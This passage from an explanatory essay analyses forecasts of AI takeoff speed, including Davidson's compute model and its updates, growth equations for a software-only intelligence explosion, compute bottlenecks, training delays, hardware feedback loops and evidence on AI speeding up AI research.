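In his aggressive case, the gap is one order of magnitude of effective compute, which grows by two orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts six months. In his conservative case, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, growth is half an order of magnitude a year, and takeoff lasts 16 years. If growth is fixed at 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, changing only the gap lengthens takeoff from about nine months to about six years. Other inputs matter much less. In a later run of the model, takeoff was only about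 four months shorter when semiconductor spending grew by 40% a year instead of 19% after the start of the investment boom.

That run comes from *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which Astral Codex Ten credits to John Crox. It tested the model with two changes:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Observed growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
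| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

With a further allowance for financial limits and slower growth, the update settled on about 2030.

The change in growth rates is easier to defend. *Takeoff speeds update* reports that Davidson's original settings made effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. Those settings imply that physical compute grows about 1.9-fold a year and software 1.2-fold. The observed rates were 4- to 5-fold and 3-fold, so the settings underestimated both by about the same factor. Astral Codex Ten gives the expected total as 3.6-fold and attributes most of the shortfall to algorithms. But it also gives 3.6-fold as the actual growth of physical compute, so the expected total may be a mistake.

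The lower requirement depends on a judgement that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Those systems had used around 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson put six factors of ten between 1% and 100% automation, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes another 5.3 and the requirement becomes

10²⁷ × 10^5.3 = 2 × 10³² FLOP

compared with 10³⁶ in the original model. The update concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence. It also takes the six factors from Davidson, so a current measurement replaces the biological anchor but the most uncertain part of his model stays in place.

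In the updated run, research barely speeds up until AI does more than 80% of it. The effective compute of the largest models then grows by about ten orders of magnitude in two years, with around four coming from hardware efficiency. The hardware figure is hard to believe, because chips improving at 49% a year would need 23 years to gain that much. The run also assumes that a new chip design reaches production in only one year, when building the factories and data centres would probably take longer. Algorithms contribute six or seven orders of magnitude in the same period. The run includes no delay between finding a better algorithm and using it, although each new AI model would still take time to train.

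A newer forecast, the AI Futures Model, does not base its calculation on the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), its original version set the compute requirement from measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. The milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Those measurements track real systems as they improve, which estimates from the retina or the genome cannot do. But someone still has to decide how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace the engineers. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's guess that serious self-improvement requires handling tasks of between a few weeks and a few months.

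## Software progress alone: the models of 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil expected better hardware to lead to a singularity, with software keeping up. The opposite forecast is that an AI company keeps the chips it already has, AI systems take over all its research, and better software alone produces a rapid takeoff. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets have supplied about 60% of the recent growth in effective compute, so this takeoff would have to happen without most of what has driven progress so far.

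### When software progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponent λ, like k in the estimate for 20 million AI researchers, describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. When β is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth rate falls as A grows.

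While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on the software itself. If a better program needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of cA^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ exceeds β, which means r = λ/β is above 1. When r is 1, the growth rate stays constant. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls even though AI does all the work, a possibility that Good overlooked in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

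The step E = kA is easiest to defend when software progress reduces the compute needed to run a model. Software progress also lets developers train more capable models with the same compute, which gives them better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this expands the effective workforce in the same proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

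*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that the quality and quantity of researchers are interchangeable. If they were, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Greater efficiency is like adding more AI researchers, but it doesn't help them with tasks they can't do.

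This could make an explosion less likely or more likely. Millions of extra copies may add little if none has good ideas, but a model slightly better than the best human researchers might add far more than a headcount suggests. Ord points out that an equation in which A measures efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

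### Tenfold progress in 17 months

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which compares progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in each. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values below 1, at which an explosion would fizzle.

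Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. For the first doubling of software quality, Chan and colleagues allow 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by

2^(1.40 − 1.01) = 2^0.39 = 1.31

and the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long. For progress to become ten times as fast, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 = 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

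4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The equation reaches infinity only about two months later, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that it no longer describes reality.

The 17 months depend on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, although economists usually set λ at 1 or below. The table keeps r at 1.39 and lowers λ:

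| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Software improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% as long | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% as long | 23 months | about 4,000-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 87% as long | 32 months | about 130,000-fold |

With the same r, the speed-up can take almost twice as long and require hundreds of times as much improvement. Its length also depends on the starting pace. If software efficiency now grows 3-fold a year, a common estimate, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the speed-up takes 29 months instead of 17.

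The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace of progress and leaves out any jump in that pace when millions of AI researchers replace a few thousand people. But the equation can't realistically describe such a jump. With λ at 1.40, it implies that a workforce 10,000 times as large would make progress 400,000 times as fast.

The economist Phil Trammell doubts that anyone could divide research among so many workers. In a piece that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, he has also argued that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity after AI has automated research. If useful research labour has a ceiling, so that E can't rise above some maximum, A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β), where t is time. With β at 1.01, that growth is nearly linear.

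### Did better software need bigger computers?

A steady growth rate makes r easy to calculate. For A^(−β)E^λ to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of research labour must equal β times the growth rate of software. Therefore

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort has roughly tripled every year. If software efficiency also triples each year, r is 1. If it grows 10-fold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training, r is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1.

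These growth rates come from years in which training compute grew about 5-fold annually, but the forecast assumes that compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that some inventions, such as the Transformer, help far more on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite those results as a gain of 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models and 1.5-fold at small scale. With research effort tripling each year, those rates give an r of 0.83 and 0.37. The estimates of r are therefore probably too high for a company that cannot add chips.

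Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, where C is a model's capability and T is its training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise C only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, AI researchers can keep inventing better methods, but C stays at T² until their company gets more compute. The hardware-pacing claim would then hold even after AI had taken over the research.

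Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they omit the large gains developers have made in later training and in the tools they build around a model. Counting researchers by their published papers could bias the estimates in either direction, since it misses people in neighbouring fields and in secretive companies. But the growth in compute is the most worrying source of error, because it may have inflated the estimates and would be absent in a takeoff on fixed hardware.

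### Can extra researchers make up for missing chips?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how well additional researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Nordhaus had used σ to ask whether cheap computing could replace labour across the economy.

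If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

In the notation of Chan and colleagues, with γ as compute's share of research costs when σ is 1, the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware are:

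| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that share, r would have to exceed 3 in the middle case, which is above all the central estimates. The last condition is even harder to meet, because if β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

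To estimate σ, they assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for their research. A company should therefore use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and σ can be calculated from the size of the increase. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their use of it so much that wages fell as a share of research costs. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, so an explosion on fixed hardware looks possible.

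But a company that trains ever larger models may also need ever larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts experiments near the size of the latest model instead of raw compute. If the latest model takes ten times as much compute to train, each such experiment does too. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

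The two versions use the same companies and years, so they disagree because they make different assumptions about what research needs. Neither estimate rests on good data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so after adjusting for training compute, little except staff numbers is left to vary. They warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

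Even the one-third figure is in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error of the same size every year wouldn't affect σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio stayed the same.

The limit that computing power places on software progress may depend more on how well small experiments predict large models. Scaling laws show that some of these predictions work over a wide range. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. That would raise the limit a great deal, but only once. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions. More efficient algorithms don't remove the limit by themselves, because companies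 would use them to train larger models as well as to run larger experiments.

### Waiting for the next model

The 17-month calculation also assumes that better software contributes to research immediately. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a training run can take three months or more. In their example, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months, so quality would double before a new model had finished training.

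In a rough calculation, λ stays at 1.40 and β at 1.01, but improvements strengthen the AI workforce only at the end of each three-month training run. After 18 months, software is about 18 times as good as at the start, compared with about 1,900 times without the delay. With the delay, progress takes more than three years to become ten times as fast as today, and its speed never becomes infinite.

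Growth driven by a feedback loop with a fixed delay can still keep accelerating. Ord distinguishes growth that outruns every exponential curve but stays finite from growth that reaches infinity by some date, and such a loop can produce only the first kind. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Many recent models would project infinite ability from this pattern, but if it continued, ability would stay finite at every date.

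The difference matters less to the people living through it. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

Companies can also avoid part of the delay by giving an existing model more training, improving the tools around it or finding a cheaper way to run it, without starting from scratch. Nobody knows how much of the delay these shortcuts can avoid. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though his mathematics doesn't rule one out. He also argues that measurements over a short period can't settle the matter, because returns that look strong now may weaken later, and weak returns may strengthen.

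### Where hardware comes back in

Tom Davidson, who built the compute-based takeoff model at Open Philanthropy, later moved to the research organisation Forethought. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written there, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compared software with two slower ways AI could improve AI: designing better chips, and working with robots to build more of them. The odds in the table are the three researchers' judgements of how likely progress would be to accelerate once AI had automated the work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

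| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the faster loops included | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print enough chips | 65% | 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | A further 10⁵-fold on Earth |

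The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. According to Forethought, each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. This fits well with the record Thorstad cites for chips, in which the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. For software, Forethought uses an estimate of only 1.2 doublings for each doubling of cognitive work, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

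The comparison makes hardware look better than it should because the five doublings also reflect spending on equipment, not just on researchers. Still, hardware research doesn't seem to lack good ideas. The delay comes from turning an idea into large numbers of chips. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year.

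In these forecasts, AI automates software research first, because that research takes place entirely on computers and AI companies have detailed records of their own work to train on. Chip design is more varied, and its specialists pass on much of what they know in person. Building chips also requires good robots.

If software progress accelerates by itself, most of the takeoff could be over before better chips or new factories have much effect. If it doesn't, the takeoff would have to wait for them, and hardware would matter a great deal. Even then, as Yudkowsky argued, there would be little reason to expect hardware progress to follow Kurzweil's curve once AI did the engineering.

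The production loop could work even without better chips. If robots can build robots, factories and power plants, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so their number grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. For the doubling time to shorten, the robots would also have to improve. A takeoff by this route would come mainly from the quantity of hardware, which price-performance doesn't measure.

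Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth might still accelerate it together. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general condition for this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In an invented example, 10% better software raises yearly software progress by 8% and yearly hardware progress by 3%, while 10% better hardware raises software progress by 3% and hardware progress by 8%. Percentage growth speeds up only if yearly progress rises by more than 10%, so neither field can accelerate alone. When both improve by 10%, yearly progress in each rises by 11%, so both accelerate.

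According to Chan and colleagues, this work shows that an explosion is possible in principle even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as AI takes over software and hardware research fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues add that the same mathematics applies to a financial feedback loop, in which a company with better AI earns more and buys more chips to train better AI. This is already happening, but it depends on rising budgets as well as software progress.

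### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's capabilities index to test whether AI progress could already keep itself accelerating, without more staff or chips. They multiplied three quantities:

- **How much extra research effort improves algorithms.** They set this at 1, meaning that 10% more effort eventually makes algorithms 10% more efficient.
- **How much better algorithms raise capability.** They estimated that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index.
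- **How much a more capable model adds to research effort.** Nobody has measured this properly.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. With the first two values, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They then estimated how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when there was little good evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Staff at Anthropic later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point.

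That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. The same calculation would give only 2% to 4% per point for those gains.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because it depends on the same uncertain returns to research as the 17-month forecast. Using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for those returns, instead of 1, lowers the threshold to between 13% and 8%. A gain of 9% per point would be enough at the bottom of that range, but only with the most generous value of both inputs, so the evidence still suggests that the feedback is too weak, though not by a wide margin. Cunningham and colleagues also think a point on the index is now worth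 more than it used to be.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up research. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56. If it stayed there, software would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would from growth in staff and compute alone (1/(1 − 0.56)). If AI had only doubled productivity, the product would be 0.28, and software would eventually improve about 1.4 times as fast.

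By Anthropic's own count, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of its research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. In the simple model used for Davidson's takeoff, where people move to whatever tasks AI can't do, automating 26% of the work makes research only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)).

The real effect could be smaller if AI does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but even its staff didn't claim to be eight times as productive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which is strong evidence that the company finds them useful. But chips that run coding models can't run experiments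 at the same time, so this growth can't continue for long without worsening a shortage of compute.

The quality of the work is also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging. In Anthropic's tests of judgement about the next step in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a real but very small example of AI improving AI. According to Whitfill and Wu, it discovered improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

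If AI is better at improving some parts of AI development than others, the result could be a short burst of progress instead of an explosion. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 1,000 times as efficient cuts the total compute by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or just under two. Progress would look very fast for a while, then almost stop until AI learned to improve the other process.

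Better data from the companies could reduce these uncertainties considerably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their results, which would test directly whether researchers can replace chips. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
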